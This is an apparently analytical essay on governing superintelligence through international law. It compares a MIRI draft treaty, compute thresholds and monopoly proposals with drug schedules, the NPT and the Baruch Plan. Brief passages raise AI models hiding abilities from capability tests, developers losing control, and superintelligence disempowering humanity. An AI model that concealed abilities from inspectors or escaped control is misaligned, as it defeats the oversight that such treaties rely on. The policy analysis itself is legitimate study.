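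Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but very few accept force against a capability that might become dangerous later. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, saying that Iraq would use it to make bombs, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. Training an AI model is even further from an armed attack than building a reactor was, because the developer may intend no harm.

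A new treaty could not easily remove this obstacle. Treaties do not bind states that have not joined them, and the Charter prevails over any agreement that conflicts with it. Members might consent in advance to strikes on their territory, though lawyers would dispute whether they could later withdraw that consent. The clearest lawful route against outsiders would be a Security Council resolution, which Russia, Britain or France could veto even if the United States and China agreed.

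Scher and colleagues reply that states have acted to protect themselves whether or not the law allowed it. Their examples include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that governments will use force to stop a weapons programme, but many states condemned the bombing campaigns as illegal. Scher and colleagues also say that a precedent shows that a measure is feasible, but not that it will work. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret nuclear programme, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the Gulf War ten years later.

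### The fear of escalation

Members of the treaty would promise not to treat a proper protective action as a provocation and not to retaliate against it. An outsider would have made no such promise and would regard an air strike on its territory as an act of war. Seven states besides the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Any member could invoke Article XII, so a nuclear-armed member could use it to justify bombing a neighbouring rival that had stayed out of the treaty.

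The attacker might also be wrong about the target. A nuclear inspector can test a sample for enriched uranium, but a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether its chips are training a model or running one. The same building might also serve hospitals and banks.

Scher and colleagues respond to these fears by arguing that leaving the threat unspoken, as most treaties do, would make it less clear and so weaken deterrence, and that writing it down lets the treaty limit how members use it. They think the threat must exist because some leaders may wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them. According to MIRI's summary, the inspections and dispute procedures are meant to give frightened governments an alternative to attacking. The whole argument rests on the judgment that a single superintelligence built outside the treaty would be about as dangerous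 as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

The argument for clarity is reasonable, since a state can avoid an attack if it knows what will provoke one. But the comparison with nuclear war justifies risking one only if catastrophe is very likely and the strike would probably prevent it. A government that thinks the danger is small will see the treaty as a pretext, and may hide its chips or put them under a nuclear-armed ally's protection. The threat might work against a weak state, as British warships did against Brazil. If the state has nuclear weapons, members would probably have to rely on withholding chips and offering something in return for joining, as Britain did when it paid Spain for the right to search its ships.

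## Where permitted use ends: drug schedules and licences

The law would have to distinguish developing superintelligence from permitted AI work before any court could convict someone of it. Drug treaties have made this kind of distinction for decades. Morphine is among the substances they control most closely, yet hospitals use it every day. Transporting ten kilograms of it can be a serious crime or a routine delivery, depending on whether the shipment has the required permits.

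### How the treaties sort drugs

The *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961, as amended* (United Nations, 1975) reserves the listed drugs for medical and scientific use and provides for prison for serious offences. The *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) extended similar controls to hallucinogens, stimulants and sedatives. Each treaty sorts its drugs into four lists, called schedules.

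| Schedule | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1961, I | Morphine, fentanyl, cocaine | Full controls |
| 1961, II | Codeine | Full controls, but the treaty does not require a prescription |
| 1961, III | Weak codeine medicines | No permit needed for each shipment |
| 1961, IV | Heroin (also in I) | Full controls, and a country may ban everything but research |
| 1971, I | LSD | Almost no use outside research |
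| 1971, II to IV | Amphetamine, diazepam | Medical use, with lighter controls further down |

The numbering is confusing because the strictest list is Schedule IV in the 1961 treaty and Schedule I in the 1971 one. The ranking depends on medical usefulness as well as danger. Fentanyl is much stronger than heroin, but anaesthetists need it, so it is not in the 1961 treaty's Schedule IV. The 1961 treaty also allows a few uses that are neither medical nor scientific. Members may, for example, allow the use of coca leaves to make a cocaine-free flavouring.

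### Who changes a schedule

A government or the World Health Organization (WHO) can propose a change to the drug schedules by notifying the UN Secretary-General. WHO experts then assess the drug, and the 53 states on the Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote. Under the 1961 treaty, the Commission decides by simple majority and can add a drug only if the WHO recommends it. In 2020 it voted 27 to 25 to take cannabis out of Schedule IV, leaving it in Schedule I.

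The 1971 treaty gives the Commission more discretion but requires a two-thirds majority. The WHO reports on how widely people abuse a drug, how much harm this does and how useful the drug is in treatment. Its findings are final on medical and scientific questions, but the Commission can also consider economic, social and legal factors.

Under the 1961 treaty, a change to the drug schedules binds each country as soon as it receives notice, and the Commission can impose temporary controls while the WHO is still studying a drug. Under the newer treaty, a change takes effect after 180 days. During that time, a government can declare that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls to a newly listed drug, but it must still license manufacturers and traders.

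### One shipment of morphine

Suppose Kenyan hospitals need 30 kilograms of morphine next year. That would relieve the pain of roughly 5,000 dying people, based on a common planning figure of about 6 grams per patient.

1. Kenya sends its estimate to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of 13 experts in Vienna. The Board can question the figure, but can amend it only with Kenya's consent. If the two disagree, the Board may publish its own estimate.
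2. Licensed farmers in India grow opium poppies on plots approved by a government agency. They must deliver all their opium to the agency, which sells some to a manufacturer in Britain.
3. The British manufacturer makes the morphine under a licence and a periodic permit that states which drugs it may make and how much.
4. A licensed Kenyan importer obtains an import certificate. British officials check the certificate and Kenya's estimate, then authorise the export of a stated quantity within a stated period.
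5. A copy of the authorisation travels with the morphine, and Britain sends another to Kenya. If the shipment lands in a third country, officials there must see the copy before letting it continue.
6. Kenyan officials record how much arrived and return the authorisation to Britain.
7. A hospital pharmacist supplies the morphine on a doctor's prescription. The hospital keeps its records for at least two years.

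The Board can compare what Britain reports sending with what Kenya reports receiving. If Kenya makes and imports more than its estimate allows, the Board deducts the excess from the following year's total. It can also alert exporting countries, which must then stop shipping the drug to Kenya for the rest of the year unless Kenya raises its estimate or the drug is essential for treating the sick.

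Estimates also cover countries outside the treaties, and the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) credits this with much of the system's success. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would deny AI chips to countries outside its treaty. For the drugs in the 1971 treaty, governments submit only voluntary assessments of need, according to LegaCarta's *Convention on Psychotropic Substances*.

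### Shortages and leaks

The system has done much better at controlling trade than at getting morphine to patients. IDPC's *INCB recommends increased morphine production for palliative care* (2025) cites INCB figures showing that palliative care used 33,547 kilograms of morphine, but at least 43,000 were needed. Low- and middle-income countries, where most of the world's people live, used only 4,750 kilograms, 14 per cent of the total.

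The world has enough raw material for medical opioids. INCB (2026) suggests that some governments submit estimates well below their patients' needs. A health ministry that bases next year's estimate on last year's consumption will repeat the shortage. But a government can raise its estimate at any time, so the ceiling alone cannot explain the shortage. Many doctors lack training in opioid use or fear prosecution, and suppliers have little reason to serve small markets that involve so much paperwork.

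The Board says that very little of the legal supply of controlled drugs is diverted to the illegal market, and that diversion of psychotropic substances has virtually stopped. This is an achievement, though the Board helps run the system it is judging. Permits also don't establish whether a patient needs the drug. American doctors wrote about 255 million opioid prescriptions in 2012, and overdose deaths involving prescription opioids reached about 17,000 in 2017. Many of the pills had passed lawfully from manufacturer to pharmacy.

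### New drugs and bans on whole families

Chemists can evade the schedules by changing a few atoms of a listed drug to make a new molecule with a similar effect. Governments have reported more than 1,200 such substances to the UN. A country can control one quickly under its own law, but an international listing requires an assessment and a vote, and sellers may have switched to another substance by then.

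Some governments have therefore banned whole chemical families. The United States temporarily banned fentanyl-related substances as a class in 2018 and made the ban permanent in 2025. China introduced a class ban in 2019. These laws specify a core structure and the changes to it that the ban covers, so a new variant is illegal before anyone has made it. They also cover molecules that may be harmless or medically useful, and scientists need special permission to study them.

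Class bans have not ended the search for substitutes. After China's ban, suppliers shifted towards selling precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and the nitazenes, another family of strong opioids, spread in several countries. Governments responded by controlling more precursors. In 2024 the Commission accepted INCB's recommendation to list two fentanyl precursors. In March 2025, according to the UN Information Service, INCB's notification system helped stop three tons of a newly listed precursor, enough to make an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl.

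Britain went further in 2016 by banning the supply of almost anything that people take for its effect on the mind. Parliament had to exempt alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and ordinary food. Shops largely stopped selling "legal highs", but street dealers kept selling them. The law shows that legislators can define an offence by effect, at least when laboratories can test for the effect and the exceptions are clear.

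### Three ways to define the AI offence

Drug schedules use one test to choose what to ban and another to enforce the ban. The WHO considers what a drug does to people, but a police laboratory only has to identify the molecule. No equally simple test can identify a superintelligence. A law could define the offence by what an AI might ultimately do, by how it performs on particular tests, or by what went into making it.

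| Basis | Example | Earliest use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI that exceeds human performance or could disempower humanity | Usually after training | Courts and experts may disagree about what qualifies |
| Capability test | AI that can copy itself to other computers unaided | During or after training | Developers can train a model to pass, or the model may hide the ability |
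| Input | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Before training | Size is a poor measure of danger |

Katalina Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, argues against proposals to ban whatever AI could lead to human extinction, because if extinction is what proves the offence, nobody will be left to enforce the law. She was partly answering tsvibt (2024), who had asked in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* whether vague definitions were a problem, since courts use them all the time. Hernandez replies that society can survive a court's mistake over whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake over which AI the ban covers.

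She also expects company lawyers to exploit any vagueness, as they do to help multinationals avoid tax, and argues that a ban that companies "80% avoided" would be useless. She would prefer to prohibit specific dangerous abilities, such as replicating without human help, acquiring resources on a large scale or deceiving people systematically. She wants strict liability, meaning punishment without proof of intent. She warns that unless the prohibited abilities are defined, politicians will resort to limiting computing power, and companies will learn to get around those limits.

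Hernandez is right that a ban must apply before the harm, but it can still define superintelligence by the harm it could cause. The MIRI draft defines it as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A court could in principle find that a system had this ability before it harmed anyone, but no safe experiment could prove it. The draft therefore infers the aim of developing superintelligence from a breach of its training limits, so inspectors only have to prove the breach.

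Her nuclear comparison also needs qualifying. She cites 8 kilograms of plutonium as the kind of clear limit that made nuclear treaties work. Inspectors use that figure to judge how much missing material would matter, not to limit how much a country may own. Japan lawfully holds tons of plutonium under inspection. The figure is therefore a better argument for monitoring and licensing than for an outright ban.

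Strict liability would be hard to combine with long prison sentences if the offence depended on abilities that the developer could not foresee. It would be fairer if the offence were exceeding a limit on computing power, since a developer can estimate how much a training run will use before starting it. The drug treaties' duty to punish covers only intentional offences.

### The American bill and today's models

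The first part of Sanders and Casar's definition requires a system to match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Whether today's models meet this requirement depends on what "human" and "broad" mean.

If superintelligence is defined by comparison with an average adult, the leading models probably qualify already. They translate between dozens of languages, write working software, summarise legal documents and solve university mathematics problems, all better than most people can. The ban would then make existing chatbots illegal to deploy as soon as it took effect.

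If the comparison is with experts doing their whole jobs, today's models probably do not qualify. METR's staff, for example, found that none of the AI evaluations designed by models were useful, despite the models' success on long software tasks. The phrase "domains or tasks" makes this stricter reading harder to defend, because a model could match people at many tasks without being able to do any whole job.

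The rest of the bill suggests that its sponsors did not mean to ban existing chatbots. It separately pauses advanced development and provides for monitoring frontier systems, which would make little sense if those systems were already illegal. American courts also tend to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and can strike down a law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The bill's broad wording could therefore result in a narrow ban or no ban.

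By most accounts, today's models fall outside the second part of the definition, which covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. But this part raises the same problem of proof as the MIRI definition. The American and British bills both avoid one weakness that Hernandez feared. She expected a ban to copy the EU's AI Act, which prohibits selling or using certain systems, mostly under threat of fines, but lets companies develop them internally. Both bills would punish development itself.

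### What the MIRI draft would permit

The MIRI draft would leave existing models in use. It would also let researchers develop AI for particular purposes, such as discovering drugs, designing materials, modelling the climate or controlling robots, provided the work did not advance general abilities. The treaty's technical body could grant exemptions from the training limits for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other work that its director-general considered safe.

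The draft's training limits work somewhat like drug schedules.

| Training run | Rule | Closest drug equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed | Unlisted substance |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Advance approval, approved methods and monitoring | Morphine |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned without an exemption | Heroin, in a country that allows it only for research |

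Unlike drug schedules, which rank substances by danger and usefulness, these limits rank training runs by size alone. Usefulness matters only when someone seeks an exemption. A large weather model would need an exemption, but a small general-purpose model trained by an unusually efficient method might not even need approval.

The draft closes some of the loopholes that Hernandez expects. Developers could not lower their FLOP count by using less precise arithmetic, because inspectors would use whichever of two counting methods gave the higher total. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so a new technique would be forbidden in them until the technical body approved it. This is stricter than most drug law, which leaves a new molecule legal until a government lists it or bans its chemical family.

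The limits would also need to change faster than drug schedules do. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, it would fall by about 42 per cent in the 180 days that the 1971 treaty allows for a new listing to take effect. The draft's director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either the United States or China could veto a lower limit in the Council, whereas no country has a veto in the Commission on Narcotic Drugs.

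### Licensing a medical model

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a medical-research model with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, three times the draft's limit. The director-general would have to judge the project safe, and the Executive Council could veto the exemption. For smaller monitored runs, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. An exempt run would presumably face checks at least as strict.

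The technical body could not classify the hospitals' model by its purpose alone. A model trained only on scans and protein structures would probably be a narrow tool. If the hospitals added general text and computer code so that it could read papers, plan experiments and run laboratory software, it might become a capable general-purpose AI, though the project would still be medical research. Before training, the body would have to judge the model from its data, its design and the results of smaller models built the same way.

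The evidence would improve during training. At the rate used earlier, a thousand H100s would take about 87 days to complete the run. Inspectors could test a saved copy of the model every week or two, and the draft would let the technical body stop the run if worrying abilities appeared. After training, the technical body could move the model to a stricter or looser class based on further tests. A narrow model might go to any hospital, while a more general one might stay in a secure data centre where doctors could send it questions.

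The morphine system is a less useful guide after that point. A hospital uses up its morphine and has to order more, so officials can match shipments against need. A model isn't used up by answering questions, and anyone who steals the weights can copy them. Yearly estimates would work better for computing power than for models. Each government could declare how much its medical researchers needed for training, and the technical body could compare that figure with the computing done on monitored chips. Governments without the expertise to estimate well might then get too little, as they do with morphine.

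The hospitals could avoid much of this by adapting an existing model. The draft requires no approval for further training that uses less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each word or word fragment. By that estimate, a model with 70 billion weights could be trained further on about 24 billion fragments, more text than all the abstracts in PubMed, the main index of medical research. This might be enough for many medical uses, but it would not give researchers a fundamentally better model.

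### Testing a model that does not exist yet

The strongest objection to scheduling AI is that nobody can test a model before building it. A chemist can make a few milligrams of a new drug and study its effects on cells and animals, and much of what the chemist learns applies to a kilogram because the molecule is the same. A small AI model is not a sample of a larger one in this way, so developers can often predict how far a larger run will reduce a model's average error, but not which new abilities will come with it. Scher and colleagues say they would rather set limits by ability, but chose computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training.

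Drug testing is less reliable than this comparison implies. Bayer sold heroin worldwide as a remedy for bronchial problems, as Buxton recounts, and doctors recognised how addictive it was only after many patients had taken it. Small tests can show what a molecule does in the body, but not how millions of people will use it. Governments could restrict heroin after discovering their mistake, but if MIRI is right, they might not be able to do the same with a superintelligence.

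With regular tests during training, inspectors would not have to predict the finished model's abilities from the plans alone. They would only have to establish that the model could not become dangerous before the next test. This is easier, but it still requires tests in which the model cannot hide its abilities and a safe margin between tests. Without these, a regulator would have to ban large general-purpose models as a class, much as governments ban fentanyl-related substances, and accept that some of the banned models would have been harmless and useful.

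## Prohibitions that exempt a few holders

A hospital can get morphine by qualifying for a permit, but under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five states keep nuclear weapons because they tested one early enough. Nearly all other states have promised not to acquire them. Some proposals for AI would create a similarly unequal prohibition by allowing one international project or group of allies to build AI that the rest of the world may not.

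### The bargain of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, Russia (in place of the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. China had tested its first bomb little more than two years before the cut-off. India exploded a device in 1974, too late to qualify, so it could join only by giving up nuclear weapons.

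Four articles contain the main bargain:

- Article I forbids the five to give nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help a state without them to get them.
- Article II commits every other member not to make or acquire them.
- Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and tells those with the technology to help the others, especially in developing countries.
- Article VI commits all members to negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

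Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that these members are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection. Each of the five can also block any amendment to the treaty.

Asterisk's *the puzzle of non proliferation* points out that the promise to disarm has no timeline. Members had one good opportunity to press for one in 1995, when they had to decide whether to renew the treaty for a fixed period or indefinitely, and they chose indefinitely.

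### Nine nuclear powers

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty, then dismantled them and joined in 1991.

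The treaty explains only part of this restraint. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) stress in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that the superpowers made non-proliferation central to their foreign policy, protecting states that complied and threatening those that did not. A country under American protection had less need for its own nuclear weapons.

The record on disarmament is weaker. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow agreed on cuts. The last treaty limiting their long-range weapons has expired, and China is adding to its arsenal.

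In May 2026 the treaty's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure largely to a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran refused it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Russia alone had blocked agreement in 2022, but this time the five recognised holders were also divided among themselves, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

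The five nuclear powers did work together to protect their own position. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five methodically removed specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. According to the United Nations, the changes weakened or deleted the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five not to assume that other states would meet their obligations if the five neglected their own. A group of six countries, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, complained that the nuclear powers had shown too little flexibility.

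None of those six has left the treaty. A state can resent the five and still gain from knowing that its neighbours have no bomb, which is probably why almost every member has stayed in such an unequal arrangement for more than half a century.

### Bans that apply to everyone

Frustration with the NPT led to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans nuclear weapons for all members alike. A nuclear power can join if it agrees to destroy its arsenal by a deadline. At the final conference, 122 states voted for the text, and more than 70 have since joined. All nine nuclear powers stayed away from the negotiations and none has joined, so the treaty has not yet eliminated any warheads.

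The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also has no privileged holders, and it has achieved far more. Its 193 members include the United States, Russia and China, and every member must accept inspections. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of these stocks in July 2023. Some members have cheated, most notably Syria, which kept using chemical weapons after it joined.

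Great powers could give up chemical weapons more easily because they had other weapons that served them better. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the same argument about biological weapons, which British analysts thought would add "negligible" deterrence beyond that of the hydrogen bomb. They also find no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Superintelligence would have no substitute, so the success of the chemical weapons ban is weak evidence about whether the United States and China would accept equal treatment.

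### International ownership and the Baruch Plan

The failed American proposal of 1946 for control of atomic energy would have given ownership of the dangerous technology to an international body. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, worked out the details, which Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) summarise in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. An Atomic Development Authority would have owned the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. It would have spread these plants among several countries so that no single state would end up with all of them if the system collapsed. National power stations would have run on "denatured" fuel, which the committee wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb.

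Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal at the UN, thought a monopoly would make inspection easier. In the speech printed as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that if only the Authority could lawfully do dangerous work, any such work by someone else would be an "unambiguous danger signal". Inspectors would not have to judge what a suspicious plant was for.

Baruch also changed the plan in ways that favoured the United States. Private industry would keep much of the mining, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could abandon the process halfway having lost very little. The Soviet counterproposal put disarmament first. All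 bombs would be destroyed within three months, national courts would punish offenders, and the veto would remain.

On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further (Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* gives the Soviet side). A parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand records the Soviet complaint that the result would be an "international trust dominated by the United States". The complaint had some basis, since the United States could usually count on a majority at the UN in those years. But unfairness was only one cause of the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude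 that by mid-1946 neither government expected agreement and both were negotiating largely for propaganda.

The order of the steps could cause a similar dispute over AI. If an agreement began with a census of chips, China would probably give up more secrecy than the United States, because the locations of many American data centres are already public.

### One lawful builder of advanced AI

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) revived the idea of an international monopoly. MAGIC would be a single, highly secure laboratory, perhaps in Singapore, and the only one allowed to train models using more than a set amount of compute. They suggested 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the same threshold the MIRI draft would later use for its training ban. Cloud companies would block larger runs elsewhere, and member states would check one another's enforcement.

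The laboratory would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build stronger ones, and if not, it would stop and wait for new research. All members would share the benefits, beginning with medical and scientific discoveries. Few would have access to the most sensitive work, because Hausenloy and colleagues accept that wide participation would make leaks more likely. They mention an agency to monitor safety methods but do not say who would run it or what power it would have over MAGIC. *Taking control* (2023), a later version, also gives MAGIC the task of preventing others from illegally developing advanced AI.

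*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers ending a general halt through a joint project that would resume development cautiously while the restrictions continued for everyone else. The paper warns that if the halt could not end until a particular state joined, that state could hold the others to the halt by refusing.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a different plan, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would form a partnership without China. Chipmakers would sell most of their advanced chips to the partnership first, and companies could later merge their projects into it. Other countries could import advanced chips if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. The paper acknowledges that going from perhaps four leading projects to one would concentrate power further,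 but compares this with the alternative of a single company or state in the lead. It does not settle what poorer countries could bargain for.

The MIRI draft would exempt no holder, but the United States and China would have vetoes in its Executive Council, so control over the treaty would be unequal. Companies that had already trained the strongest models could also keep selling them, so the halt would preserve some of the current leaders' advantage.

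| Arrangement | Who may hold or build | Who checks the holder | What the others receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Five states keep nuclear weapons | The IAEA, only where they volunteer | Civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament |
| MAGIC | One international laboratory | Left largely open | Discoveries, and later a share of the income |
| US-led partnership | The United States, allies and companies | Mainly the partner governments | Chips, if their AI rules pass inspection |
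| MIRI draft | Nobody, while the halt lasts | The treaty's inspectors check all members | Existing AI, narrow tools and protection from others' projects |

### What an exemption buys

Powerful states are more likely to support a ban that preserves their lead than one that removes it. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that such a ban is easier to maintain, because a new holder disturbs the balance less when others already have the technology, just as the tenth state to get nuclear weapons matters much less than the first. Equal limits could also be more dangerous if they broke down, since several closely matched rivals would each be tempted to rush ahead.

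A joint project would also give researchers a lawful place to work on advanced AI. Governments that expected to share its discoveries would have less reason to start secret projects, and the world would give up less during a long halt. Inspection would be simpler for the reason Baruch gave. If no state could lawfully run a large cluster, inspectors would not have to find out what each cluster was computing. But a strict rule would also shut down the clusters that run ordinary services, unless the monopoly supplied those services too.

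Leading states might accept a shared project more readily before they know which of them will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power and resources that follow superintelligence to a 20 per cent chance of getting all of them. For example, if a government values a share at its square root, so that each increase matters less than the one before, the guaranteed share is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. A government that cared mainly about dominating the other would take the gamble.

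The difficulty is making the winner keep its promise to share, because it has no further reason to once it is ahead. The non-nuclear states have waited since 1970 for the five nuclear-weapon states to honour Article VI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest two safeguards that would not depend on goodwill. Training runs could require digital keys from several governments, or the laboratory could be built where any major power could bomb it. The second safeguard would fail if the laboratory had already copied its model elsewhere.

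### When the holder is also in danger

The case for exempting a few holders assumes that they can control the technology. Reducing the number of owners helps a great deal if the danger of superintelligence is misuse, but if the danger is that nobody can control the system, an exempt holder could cause the same catastrophe as anyone else.

Suppose four laboratories are each about to build a superintelligence, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 34 per cent. With a single builder it falls to 10 per cent, and perhaps lower, since a builder without rivals can take more time. But if each laboratory's chance of losing control is 95 per cent, having a single builder only reduces the overall risk from almost 100 per cent to 95 per cent. The laboratories would probably make similar mistakes, so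 the benefit of having fewer of them would be smaller than in this calculation.

MAGIC's supporters could reply that MAGIC would stop development if it could not prove its systems safe. That safeguard would depend on good outside inspection. The NPT is a poor model for this because it requires inspections of everyone except the holders, while an AI treaty would have to require the closest inspection of the holder.

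Emery-Xu and colleagues think a non-proliferation club works best when holders eventually have little to gain from taking further risks. The United States and the Soviet Union reached that point once each could retaliate after any attack, because extra warheads then added little. If every improvement in AI keeps offering a large advantage, club members will keep taking risks, and the club will only reduce how many do.

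A monopoly that did control its system would still be dangerous, because it could use the system to dominate others. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a successful joint project could become powerful compared with any one member. Emery-Xu and colleagues hope that an international laboratory would have no armed forces with which to dominate anyone, though they worry that a group of states might capture it. The lack of armed forces seems a weak safeguard against superintelligence, which might be able to do enormous damage through computer networks alone.

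### What excluded states have said

The objection that such prohibitions are unfair predates any AI proposal. India has always rejected the NPT as discriminatory. In 1998, after India's second round of nuclear tests, the politician Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid". Although India built its weapons outside the treaty, the United States still later agreed to civil nuclear trade with India.

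Governments outside the leading group have said little about an international monopoly on AI, but they have said a lot about access to it. At the Paris summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South. More than 140 countries co-sponsored a 2024 UN resolution that called for help in building AI capacity in developing countries. China drafted it, and a year later Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China has an interest in saying so because American export controls target it, but the resolution's wide support suggests that many poorer countries share the concern.

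Emery-Xu and colleagues predict that states of the Global South would hesitate to trust richer ones with a monopoly. Exclusion would also harm these states more than it does under the NPT. A country without a bomb can still have a modern economy, but AI may become part of most industries, and the chips that run it can also train it. Remote access to a shared model would give these states many of AI's benefits without giving them the chips or the weights. But whoever ran the model could cut off a country's hospitals and ministries in a political dispute, whereas a reactor that already has its fuel can keep running if its supplier cuts it off.

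## How prohibitions erode

A government that has joined a prohibition and no longer likes it has four main options. It can exempt itself from part of the ban, break it openly, withdraw from it, or redefine what it covers. Governments have done all four in the past fifteen years.

### Bolivia's exemption for coca

Coca leaves contain less than 1 per cent cocaine, and people in the Andes have chewed them or made tea from them for thousands of years. *The World Health Organization coca review* (Jelsma 2026) compares the effect to that of coffee. The Single Convention of 1961 nevertheless required Bolivia to end coca chewing. Bolivia asked the other members to delete this requirement. According to WOLA, a human rights group in Washington, 18 states opposed the change, which was enough to block it.

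A state can normally make a reservation, exempting itself from part of a treaty, only when it joins. Bolivia therefore left the convention on 1 January 2012 and applied to rejoin with a reservation. Blocking its return required objections from a third of the members, or 61 of 183 states, according to UNODC's *Bolivia to re-accede to UN drug convention*. The United States organised objections from the whole G8. The INCB warned that Bolivia's success would "undermine the integrity of the global drug control system", according to UNGASS on Drugs' *Bolivia wins a rightful victory on the coca leaf*. Only 15 states objected, and Bolivia's membership resumed in February 2013. The reservation, printed in the United Nations' *C.N.94.2013.TREATIES-VI.18 (Depositary Notification)* (2013), allows coca chewing, coca tea and enough cultivation to supply both. Bolivia must still control coca grown for cocaine.

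Iceland had already done the same. It left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the ban on commercial whaling.

In 2023 Bolivia tried to change the rule for everyone by asking the WHO to review the coca leaf's place in the schedules. The reviewers found no evidence that the leaf meaningfully harms public health. The WHO's expert committee still recommended keeping it in Schedule I, because cocaine is easy to extract from it. WHO (2026) explained that the Commission on Narcotic Drugs did not need to vote in March, since the committee had proposed no change.

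*Coca review denouement*, by TNI, a research institute that favours drug law reform, criticises this reasoning. It estimates that a trafficker would need about 700,000 tea bags to extract a kilogram of cocaine, and points out that other treaty articles would still control coca growing. The tea-bag estimate addresses the fear about exported tea, but not the fear about larger harvests. Bolivian cultivation rose 7 per cent to 36,400 hectares in 2025, according to Confirmado's *Los cultivos de hoja de coca en Bolivia se incrementaron* (2026). *Record Coca Crops in Bolivia Feed a Growing Global Cocaine Demand* (Vicent Fernández, 2026) calls this a record and reports a widening gap between the crop and legal demand. But the increase happened while coca was in Schedule I, so that listing evidently did not prevent it.

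### Legal cannabis inside the drug treaties

Uruguay legalised cannabis in 2013 and Canada in 2018. Both stayed in the 1961 convention, which permits only medical and scientific use. Canada's foreign minister told senators that the law would put the country in contravention of the drug treaties, while Uruguay argued that its human rights obligations came first. The International Narcotics Control Board considers such laws a breach (UN Information Service, 2023). The board can recommend that other countries stop trading controlled drugs with an offender, but has not done so over cannabis. Such an embargo would mainly hurt hospital patients.

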